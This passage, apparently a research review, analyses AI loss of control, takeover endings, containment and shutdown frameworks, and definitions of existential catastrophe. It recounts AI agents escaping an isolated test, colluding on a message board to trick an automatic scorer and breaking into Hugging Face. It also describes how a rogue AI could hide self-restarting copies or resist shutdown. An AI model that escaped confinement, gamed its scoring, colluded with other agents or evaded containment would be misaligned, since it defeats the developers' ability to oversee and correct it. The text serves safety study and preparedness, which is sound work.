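Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100, with each tenfold increase adding about 7 points. Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They took the figure from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, or 71 points.

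The literature contained too little about persistence, the second axis, to estimate it separately, so the paper uses the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence. All 12 scenarios therefore score the same on both axes and lie on the graph's diagonal. The paper justifies this by arguing that harm costs more the longer it lasts, and that severity and persistence were roughly equivalent in these scenarios. That may be right for blackouts and pandemics, but with this method the graph could not have shown a loss that was mild but permanent, or severe but brief, even if the literature had contained many examples.

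The verbal definitions leave the same gap. Suppose a program copies itself into most of the world's computers and nobody can ever remove it, but it only wastes $100 million of electricity a year. It isn't a deviation, because people can't easily stop it, or bounded, because they can't contain it at any price, or strict, because it is nowhere near maximally severe. The dollar scale does classify the program, but the result doesn't make sense. The program would count as a deviation for 14 years, until its total cost passed $1.4 billion. It would then become a bounded loss of control, although nothing about it had changed, and would reach 100 points after five and a half million years.

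Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are not exact and that economic damage is an imperfect measure. Their scale may be good enough for its intended purpose, helping officials tell a nuisance from a catastrophe, but it is much less useful for telling whether people will get a second attempt. They also excluded human disempowerment because they found it too uncertain, so none of their 12 scenarios ends in permanent AI rule over a living population. And they warn that loss of control can happen gradually, and that people may not know when it happened. An AI system that nobody could stop, but that had not yet done anything harmful, would have caused no damage to measure.

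### Three kinds of disempowerment

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), deals with the subject that the taxonomy leaves out. It starts by distinguishing power over someone from the power to do something. If I have power over you, I can get you to do what you otherwise wouldn't. If I have the power to build a house, you may be no worse off. AI systems that pursue their aims need the power to do things, so humans don't necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it.

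Bales distinguishes three ways humans might lose control. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who trains a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life, one with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is losing influence over the course of civilisation.

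Domination and incapacitation can occur separately. AI systems might grow rich, hire people to work for them, and forbid a few dangerous technologies. On a strict view of what makes power legitimate, this is domination, because the systems use their power for their own ends. But the employees might live as well as before, or better. Conversely, an AI system that took all the farmland for its factories would incapacitate people without giving anyone an order.

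Disenfranchisement can also occur without incapacitation. Bales imagines that humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because humans have weapons that could survive an attack and do enough damage in return to make taking the Earth not worth the risk. Humans would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy, but they would still govern themselves. Bales does not settle whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how bad it would be. Humans in this scenario would have only partly regained control. They might be able to decide what anyone built on Earth, but they could not correct or stop the systems that had left.

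An AI system's reasons for ruling people may also disappear as it improves. Bales points out that a system gains from controlling humans only if it is strong enough to do so but still weak enough for their labour to be useful or their resistance to be a threat, a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system that grew beyond this range might stop giving people orders and leave them alone, particularly if its aims were modest. People would then be free of its rule without having defeated it, and they would be less able than ever to correct it. Their freedom would also be fragile, since a system that has no use for people has one less reason to avoid harming them.

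How likely these outcomes are depends on the aims AI systems turn out to have. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more plausible if a system's aims are what Bales calls broadly scoped, covering vast distances and the far future, so that it always has a use for more resources. A system whose only aim is to give good advice on a share price within the next minute has little reason to take over a civilisation. Bales thinks the arguments for expecting the most extreme kind of AI are still speculative, but his three categories are useful whether or not he is right.

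### The definitions applied to endings B and C

In ending B, most people survive a war and then live under AI rule forever. In ending C, a billion people die, but after a year the survivors shut down the last copy of the system. The table compares both with the deleted database.

| | Deleted database | Ending B | Ending C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, read literally | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control until the shutdown |
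| 2025 edition | No loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control, unless people could see early on how to win |
| 2026 edition | No loss of control | Loss of control, because regaining it is impossible | Loss of control, because regaining it is extremely costly |
| The three degrees | Deviation | Strict on one reading, no clear place on another | Bounded |

Only the three degrees put endings B and C in different categories, and even they don't classify ending B clearly. Stix and colleagues use existential catastrophe as the boundary of strict loss of control, and describe it as the point at which humanity absolutely loses control over its future. Ending B fits that description. But they also say that strict loss of control causes maximum damage or suffering, which doesn't fit a world where most people survive and get married.

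Their scoring method makes things worse because it uses one figure for both severity and persistence. Suppose, as a rough guess, that $550 trillion stands for the loss of all eight billion people and that each death costs the same. A billion deaths would then cost about $69 trillion, so ending C would score 94 on both axes, even though its loss of control lasted only a year. If the war in ending B killed 100 million people, that ending would score 87 on both. Ending B, where the loss of control is permanent, would therefore be rated less persistent than ending C. One could put a price on permanent AI rule and add it to the cost of the deaths in ending B, but nobody has a good way to set that price.

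Bales's categories describe ending B better. It is permanent disempowerment, which means disenfranchisement that never ends. It probably also involves domination, at least in the sense that the rulers could override anyone without considering that person's interests. Whether it involves incapacitation depends on how they rule. People who can farm, marry and elect a town council still have a good deal of control over their own lives, and some may have more than they had before the war, but that control doesn't help them correct the failure.

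Ending C is the reverse. The war incapacitates people all over the world for a year, and the harm to a billion of them is irreversible. The survivors meet the first condition for regaining control by shutting down the last copy, but they may not meet the second, which is the power to decide what anyone builds next.

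## How control could be regained, and when it could not

In ending C, people take a year to shut down the last copy of the escaped system. Few researchers have worked out how to do this, because most work on dangerous AI is about preventing an escape. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) blames this neglect on the assumption that nobody could manage such an incident, and sets out a framework for managing one.

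### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A response plan can't help when regaining control is impossible, so his plan is for cases where it is possible but extremely costly.

Regaining control begins with containment, which stops the AI system from acting freely. A system needs data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots to operate worldwide against people's wishes. Gruetzemacher proposes cutting these off. Responders may not know which machines the system is using, so they may have to switch off many that it isn't using. Containment doesn't have to destroy the system, and copies may survive on disks in buildings without power.

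Neutralisation removes those copies or makes sure that they can't start again. People can safely restore the power and the networks only after that. If they do it sooner, the same system can start up again on the same machines. They may then be worse off than before containment, because the system may have learned how people fight it. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, together with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments seem to be relaxing their measures.

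Governments would face strong pressure to relax the shutdown measures early. A system that stayed dormant for six months would look much like one that no longer existed, and more people would die each month the shutdown continued. Gruetzemacher knows of only one sure way to regain control, which is to leave some of the infrastructure off indefinitely or replace the computers and networks. He doubts that governments would do this unless the incident had already come close to destroying humanity.

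Recovery means restoring food supplies, hospitals, finance and government. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by more than its speed. He would consider it inadequate if it repaired the electrical grid but left power with a few people or ruled out other ways of dealing with AI later. His standard is close to the second condition for regaining control, that people can decide what anyone builds next.

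Neutralisation is much harder if the AI system resists it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial losses of control, in which a system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which no system is trying to. In an accidental loss, for example, trading programs might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market of money before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the programs from one another ends the problem, so for accidental losses Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic devices that people install in advance and can easily reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when conditions become unsafe.

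An adversarial system could disable a circuit breaker or wait for the reset. When control is lost to such a system, Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate step by step, with more senior people authorising each harsher measure, and to keep every measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Responders who mistook an adversarial loss for an accidental one might reset the system and let the adversary back in. He admits that his framework doesn't explain how responders would tell the difference.

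*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which players practised making the first decisions during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Acting as the US president's senior security advisers, they had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response.

### Shutting down power and production

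Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes.

| | Against an adversarial system | For an accidental loss |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches, points at which a human must approve the next step |
| Class 1 | Shutting down networks and denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns by national regulators |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production, at the price of catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

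His rule is that a measure is justified only if the incident would do at least roughly as much harm as the measure itself. A Class 2 shutdown would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so he would reserve it for cases in which human disempowerment is imminent. Humans could be disempowered without going extinct, so under this rule governments might let people die to keep humans in charge.

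Suppose that a global shutdown would kill a billion people and has an even chance of stopping the AI system. If the system would otherwise kill all eight billion people, the shutdown reduces expected deaths to 4.5 billion, because one billion die for certain and the other seven billion have an even chance of dying. If a takeover would kill half of all people on average, as Greenblatt guesses in his notes on fatalities, the shutdown reduces expected deaths from 4 billion to 2.75 billion. But if the system would rule forever without killing anyone, the shutdown kills a billion people for an even chance that the rest stay in charge. Some people would think that worth it for the sake of every later generation, but many of those who died would probably have preferred to live under AI rule.

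Officials would have to choose without knowing which of these cases they were in. Gruetzemacher says they would need extremely high confidence that the threat was real, but might not get it quickly. He mostly rejects automatic triggers for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe. He makes an exception for cases where the loss of control has damaged people's ability to respond. Triggers with extreme thresholds might then be useful, and a shutdown might have to be the default if nobody could reach the people who run the infrastructure.

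If countries had emergency food, medical supplies and backup power, a shutdown would kill fewer people, and officials would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have studied how to feed humanity after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings.

### What RAND found about a global response

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could try, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened people on a vast scale.

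The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Nobody can find out how much damage the pulses would do without setting one off. Buildings weaken them, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, while power grids are vulnerable. The attack could therefore harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

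Another option is to shut down the internet, but it has no single off switch. Traffic passes through more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private connections. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect all of these in time. The United States might find it easier to disable the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, but people need that service more than a capable AI does, since the AI could use the addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to eradicate it, and organise this without the internet.

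The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. One kind of program would spread and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, while another would hunt for copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these programs highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two options. A hunter program would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue system yet remain under human control, and he thinks it may be impossible to meet both requirements. Its main advantage would be that it could openly use whole data centres while the rogue system scavenged for computing power. In the invented case, that advantage would be smaller, because the escaped system already runs in data centres in dozens of countries.

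Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread globally, and that prevention therefore matters most. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that would require long negotiations with other governments. So his study gives good reason to doubt that one country could regain control by improvising, but it is weaker evidence about what a group of countries could do with a plan agreed in advance. Vermeer recommends making such plans.

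### The break-in at Hugging Face

At least once, in July 2026, people regained control of AI systems that had broken out of their confines. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, could hack. It ran the tests in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents began reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

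*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

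OpenAI had lost control of what the agents did, but it still controlled the machines they ran on. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The next day it linked the activity to its own agents and took the first steps to contain them. By 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. They later found one more version of the model in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI raised the alarm that led to the response 11 days after the first escape, and shut down the last version it found 21 days after the escape.

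OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, after the agents caused an outage, security staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

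This was containment without neutralisation on a small scale. OpenAI put the same models back to work on the same kind of test, with the same reasons to cheat, so no agent had to hide and wait. Earlier agents had also left material behind, and on 19 July agents running a different unreleased model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access to the service.

The incident also counts against Gruetzemacher's hope that a response can work well even if detection works badly. OpenAI could have stopped the agents all along, but the people who could have given the order did not understand what was going on.

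The incident is much weaker evidence about AI systems that could resist being stopped. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and the published accounts don't describe them fighting the shutdown. They were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A system that had spent months preparing for people to try to switch it off would be much harder to stop. The account of the shutdown is also OpenAI's own, because the outside investigators did not examine its safeguards or repairs, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it did show how easily capable agents can get out and how long their makers may take to notice.

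### What makes a loss permanent

People can correct an AI system only if they can still act on it, for example by retraining it, switching it off, or persuading it to stop. Without any means of control, they can't correct even a machine that isn't resisting, as when engineers lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars after a faulty command cut off contact. A hostile system would have a reason to block every means of control it could find.

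People who can't reach the software may still be able to cut off what it needs to run. As long as they run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the computer chips, they can refuse to continue. An AI that controlled enough robots to do this work could keep running without them. To be safe from people, it would have to run for itself the same five kinds of infrastructure that Gruetzemacher wants to be able to shut down. In Vermeer's study, the existentially threatening AI can already function without human maintainers.

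Copies are another obstacle. Suppose a system has made 1,000 copies of itself, and searchers have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. Their chance of finding all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A copy is harmless while it has nothing to run on, so people might regain control without finding every copy if they could control every large group of computers from then on. Copies on spacecraft, or in a country that refused to cooperate, would make even that impossible.

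Human dependence on AI can make a system permanent even if people know exactly how to stop it. If AI systems run the farms, the water supply and the hospitals, and few people remember how to manage without them, switching them off could kill more people than any government would accept. Regaining control would still be possible, but if every generation refuses to accept those deaths, the result is the same as if it were impossible.

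The loss of control would be permanent only if the AI systems stayed in power. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that they could. Lock-in means that something about the world, such as who rules and for what ends, becomes stable for a very long time. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want something else. An AI system doesn't have to age. It could store exact digital copies of its goals in many places, compare the copies to correct errors, and restart earlier versions of itself to check that the goals of later ones hadn't changed. If it also faced no rival strong enough to overthrow it, the three think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

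They argue only that this is possible, and they assume that somebody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal. A misaligned system that had just seized power might not know how, and it would then have its own alignment problem each time it built a more capable successor. It might therefore build successors slowly, or build one that overthrew it, but neither would necessarily help people.

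### Losing control without a single event

An escape or a war gives people something to respond to. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a loss of control without any such event in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies replace workers with cheaper AI systems. Governments begin to get more of their revenue from AI companies than from people's wages, and their armies need fewer soldiers. AI systems write more of what people read and provide more of their companionship. Nobody seizes power, and each decision may seem reasonable to whoever makes it.

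According to Kulveit and his co-authors, institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers can quit, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AI systems replace all three, people lose this leverage and have to rely on laws and elections, which may not protect them for long. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour would have less reason to listen to them.

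Gruetzemacher calls this process slow capture and treats it as an accidental loss of control, because no AI system is plotting against anyone. But circuit breakers, his remedy for accidental losses, don't suit it well. A circuit breaker reacts to a sudden change, and slow capture takes years. Disconnecting the AI systems from everything that depends on them would shut down much of the economy. It would then be hard to go back to how things were, because many of the people who knew how to run a country without AI would have retired or died.

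On the other hand, gradual disempowerment may stay reversible for a long time. If AI systems obey their owners, and the owners obey the law, a parliament can still tax the systems, restrict them or give every citizen a share in them. This would take many decisions over many years, most of them against the interests of someone powerful. Some argue that people with honest and capable AI advisers would see the danger coming and agree on what to do. But Kulveit and his co-authors think that systems which do what their users want could still disempower people, because the users are competing with each other and any who held back would fall behind. If they are right, advice alone won't be enough, and people will need an agreement they can enforce while they still have some leverage.

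### How AI rule might end

Even if people could not remove ruling AI systems, something else might. A small yearly risk adds up over time. If AI rule had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, it would have an even chance of ending within 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. No human government has been nearly that stable. Calling AI rule permanent is therefore a strong claim, and it depends on something like the error correction that Finnveden et al. describe.

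The AI systems might break down on their own. This is most plausible early on, when they might depend on a few chip factories they can't yet rebuild. Later, spare parts and distant copies would make a complete failure much less likely. A breakdown might not help people anyway. If everyone lived in shelters where an AI system supplied the air, they would die when it failed.

Several AI systems with different aims might also fight one another. One side might offer people a share of power in return for their help, as rival kings have sometimes done with towns and parliaments. But systems with their own robots and factories might not want anything from people, and a war between such systems could easily kill everyone as a side effect. The systems might instead avoid war by dividing the world among themselves, since fighting would waste resources they all wanted.

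**Voluntary return of power** does not depend on human strength. An AI system that cared slightly about people might give the Earth back to them, or it might outgrow its reasons for ruling them, as Bales suggests. But people would regain control only if the system also let them retrain it or switch it off. It might allow this if its aims changed, but a system that had seized power to pursue its aims would probably protect them from change.

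Revolts against human rulers often succeed because soldiers and officials stop obeying orders. AI soldiers might never stop obeying an AI ruler, especially if they ran the same software. Rebels would have to plan where no AI system could observe them, then cut off the ruling system's power supply, networks and factories. They would have to do this without an army, and even governments with armies might fail at it.

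A revolt is most likely to work soon after a takeover, when the AI systems may still need some human labour and people still remember how to run things themselves. Conflict among AIs could come much later, but by then people might have little to gain from it. So if people don't regain control early, they may have to depend on the goodwill of whatever rules them.

### Can preparation make the impossible merely costly?

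Gruetzemacher claims that preparation can, in some cases, change regaining control from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, robots could be built to stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission, enforced by hardware so that no software could override it. Every large source of electricity could also have a physical off switch under human control. Even a superintelligence far cleverer than its opponents would still need electricity and be subject to physics and mathematics. If such measures blocked the reliable routes to power, it would have to use riskier ones, such as persuading people to help it.

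Intelligence alone doesn't power a data centre. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws, but they ran on machines that OpenAI could switch off. A system in that position can do a great deal of harm, but it hasn't taken control permanently.

In his examples, Gruetzemacher assumes for the sake of argument that systems that are secure today would withstand a superintelligence, which is much of what his opponents deny. Even if a code is mathematically unbreakable, the device that uses it may have a flaw. OpenAI's test environment also relied on barriers that were supposed to hold. Whoever guards the off switch can be deceived, bribed or frightened. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would need further measures, and suggests regulating technologies such as genetic engineering more closely, so that an AI system that did persuade someone would have access to fewer weapons.

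He also wants experts to list every condition that keeps recovery possible. Nobody could be sure the list was complete, and a superintelligence would need only one omission to make recovery impossible. Blocking the easiest ways of doing this would still help against weaker systems, but it would not show that people could regain control from the strongest ones.

The safeguards would also have to last indefinitely. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and access to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. They think this danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because a system with the right aims can still malfunction. Every company whose robots had to wait for human permission would have a reason to want that rule relaxed, and every country would have to trust that the others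 were keeping it.

Gruetzemacher says that these measures are politically tractable and that work on them can start immediately, and he contrasts them with proposals to slow AI development. This claim seems fair for food stores and backup power, which would also be useful in other disasters. It is harder to believe for his full programme, because he says that it would need significant resources, that it is unclear which organisations could manage it, and that many of the measures might have little effect unless most of the world adopted them.

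His claim is most convincing for AI systems that are not far beyond human ability and still depend on infrastructure that people run. Preparation could easily decide whether people recover from a failure of such a system. For the superintelligence MIRI describes, the claim is mostly a hope that some barriers will hold. Vermeer's doubts about improvised measures are a good reason to prepare, but not evidence that preparation would work.

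Preparation might also affect how many people die. Gruetzemacher expects it to deter AI systems, since a system that is unsure of winning may not try. But he adds that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway. Stronger defences would also leave more AI systems unsure of winning, and Greenblatt expects those systems to kill the largest share of people. Preparation could therefore make takeover attempts less likely to happen or succeed, but deadlier when they do happen.

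## Humanity's long-run prospects

Defences that make takeovers rarer but deadlier might still be worth having, depending partly on how many people would die and how much worse a takeover would make everything afterwards. In the third meaning of recovery, humanity regains its long-run prospects, meaning the range and expected value of the futures open to it. Philosophers have written mostly about how humanity could lose these prospects.

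### Three definitions of existential catastrophe

Probably the most cited definition of existential risk comes from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs if either of these happens.

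Bostrom sorts these catastrophes into four classes, which he defines using the idea of technological maturity. A civilisation reaches this stage when it can produce nearly as much, and control nature nearly as well, as any civilisation ever could.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
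- Flawed realisation: civilisation reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Ending A, in which everyone dies, looks like the first class. Ending B, in which AI permanently rules a living population, is harder to classify. It is stagnation if only the humans count as part of the civilisation, but it may be flawed realisation if the AI rulers also count and go on to develop every useful technology.

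In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The lasting result could be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but terrible, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord gave examples of the last two in an interview with Andy Fitch. A disaster might ruin the environment so badly that people remained foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime might enslave the whole world.

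Ord had earlier co-written a definition that does not require the loss to be permanent. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a regime that conquers the Earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can ever escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime had already done most of the damage. Bostrom's definition avoids this mistake by counting the conquest as the catastrophe.

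They then change the example so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this conquest is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, so it seems that none took place. Yet before the conquest, people had almost as much reason to prevent it as to prevent one with no chance of escape.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The conquest qualifies because it makes a good future very unlikely. Later losing the remaining chance of escape would be a second catastrophe. Escaping would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale.

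### What makes a loss unrecoverable

Bostrom's definition requires the destruction of potential to be permanent. Ord's official wording doesn't mention permanence, but *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) notes that Ord intends it too. Requiring permanence raises the problem of how to treat small chances of recovery.

Greaves concludes that humanity's potential is most sensibly measured by expected value, which brings Ord's later definition back to his earlier one. Greaves thinks that measuring it by the best future still possible is too strict, because almost nothing is literally impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. A more realistic case is a world dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best future would still be possible, so by that measure humanity would have lost hardly anything.

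She also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course. She rejects this measure, arguing that people fear many of these catastrophes, including permanent dictatorship, because they don't expect humanity to follow that course.

Her own definition requires a permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Leaving permanence aside, the test for an event C is:

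E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

V is the value of the future, E denotes expected value, and X is immediate, painless extinction. The left side is how much expected value C destroys. The term in square brackets is how much X would destroy, and α is the fraction of that loss that counts as large. Greaves suggests setting α at 90 percent but says 50 percent would also be reasonable. She also requires the loss to be permanent, which excludes a case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people, then dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could be as bad as extinction, but it would not damage the prospects of anyone who came later.

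Greaves takes "if C" to be about what C would cause, rather than what people would learn from it. Suppose that a dictatorship uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else keeps hoping and organising. If they one day discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, so a definition based on what people learn might count the discovery as the catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, because the discovery would reveal that people were trapped but wouldn't cause it.

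The people in ending B might be in this position: they could reasonably hope for generations to regain control, although they had lost any real chance of it on the first day. People could also make the opposite mistake and judge a loss permanent when recovery is still possible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will never come, and that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that the loss is already irreversible. They want anyone who claims that a loss is permanent to show that the damage is severe and explain why every route to recovery would stay closed.

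Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned with whether the loss is in fact permanent, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord with how bad the odds have become. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count a takeover that left people a 1 percent chance of escape as an existential catastrophe at once, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki would call it permanent disempowerment only if nobody could ever escape.

Ord told Fitch that existential risks by definition do not let people learn from their mistakes, because after a catastrophe "we won't have a next time". That is true if an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but it doesn't follow from the definition Ord wrote with Cotton-Barratt, under which people could still escape and try again. So showing that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe in that sense wouldn't show that humanity gets only one chance.

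### Rebuilding after a collapse

Civilisation can collapse without humanity dying out. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as irreversible only if survivors permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, which need not have today's institutions or technology. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so some could probably adapt. Two disasters that kill the same number of people may have very different results if only one destroys the survivors' knowledge and ability to organise.

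*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models collapse and recovery using two quantities. The recovery fraction is how much knowledge, technology and other resources a civilisation preserves through a collapse, and the recovery delay is how long rebuilding takes. People can improve both in advance, for example by storing "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway already holds more than a million seed samples that could help survivors restart agriculture.

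This work suggests that collapse need not be permanent, though not that recovery is certain. It applies fairly well to ending C, in which people destroy the escaped system and then rebuild, but poorly to ending B. Unlike the bombs after a nuclear war, the AI systems would still be active after a takeover, and they might stop people from building anything that could threaten them.

Even in ending C, survivors who restored the old chip factories and data centres would also restore the means to train another dangerous system. A slow recovery might be safer if they used the time to agree on what not to build.

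### A formula for the value of what is left

A simple formula shows how survival and control affect the value of the future after a takeover. Let s be the chance that humans survive, and r the chance that they regain control if they do. Let c be the value of the future if they regain control, and a its value if AI rule lasts. Extinction counts as zero, and 1 is the expected value of the future just before the takeover. Then:

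expected value = s × [r × c + (1 − r) × a]

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that s is 0.75, r is 0.05, c is 0.9 and a is 0.1. The part in brackets is (0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.1), or 0.14. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.105, or about 0.11.

| | Expected value | Share of the earlier value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.11 | Just under 90% |
| Everyone is sure to avoid extinction (s = 1) | 0.14 | 86% |
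| Survivors have an even chance of regaining control (r = 0.5) | 0.38 | About 62% |
| AI rule is much better for the future (a = 0.8) | 0.60 | About 40% |

If the loss is permanent, the takeover with the starting values counts as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test when α is 50 percent, but falls just short when α is 90 percent. Of the changes in the table, only the one to a brings the loss below 50 percent. In that row, survivors still have only a 5 percent chance of regaining control, and the probability of extinction is still 25 percent.

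These changes differ in size, so the table doesn't show which one people should work on. A fairer comparison raises each chance by one percentage point. With the starting values, an extra point of r adds about 0.006, roughly four times as much as an extra point of s. But if a is 0.8, AI rule is nearly as good as human control, so survival matters more than regaining control, and an extra point of s adds more than ten times as much as an extra point of r.

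The value of s matches Greenblatt's estimate of a one in four chance that a takeover kills everyone, but the formula treats eight billion survivors the same as a few thousand kept in a zoo. Raising s while holding a fixed also assumes that the extra survivors live as well as the others would have. If an AI system saved them only because it cared just enough to provide bare shelter, the average value of life under its rule would fall, and the gain could be much smaller than 0.03.

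There is no data for estimating r. It also combines all the ways of regaining control, so a victory after a year and a revolt after ten thousand years count the same. And r depends on why people survived. People who survived because the AI system was weak would have a better chance of defeating it than people whom a very strong system spared.

Setting c at 0.9 assumes that a takeover does only modest damage to the future if people reverse it. That would be too optimistic if the winning governments kept their emergency powers or soon lost to another AI system. But c could also be above 1. The expected value of the future before the takeover already reflected the risk of one, so if the survivors had learned how to prevent another, their prospects might be better than before, despite all the deaths.

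The term a affects the result more than anything else in the formula, and it may not be positive. If most people under AI rule had lives worse than no life at all, a might be −0.1. The expected value would then be about −0.04, and making survival certain would lower it to −0.05. Anyone who claims that survival is always good must therefore assume that AI rule would not be that bad.

The value of a also affects how much survivors lose when their last chance of regaining control disappears. With the starting values, their prospects fall from 0.14 to 0.10, a loss of less than a third, because most of the remaining value comes from life under AI rule. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this loss a second catastrophe because they assume that most of the remaining value comes from the chance of escape, which would be right if a were zero.

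### Is life without power a catastrophe?

In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov distinguishes three outcomes that people often conflate when discussing AI "doom": eutopia (a good place), disempowerment and extinction. Nesov argues that disempowerment causes the most confusion, because some people hear it as implying extinction, while others think it could be a perfectly good future.

Nesov sets a high standard for eutopia. Biological humans would have the resources and freedom to become transhuman, going beyond present human limits by, for instance, thinking faster or running on a computer. There would be no fixed limit on how much they could come to matter. They would direct these changes themselves, and anyone who preferred to remain an ordinary human would keep reasonable resources. If AI systems let a few people grow more powerful but gave them only ornamental roles, that would still count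 as disempowerment.

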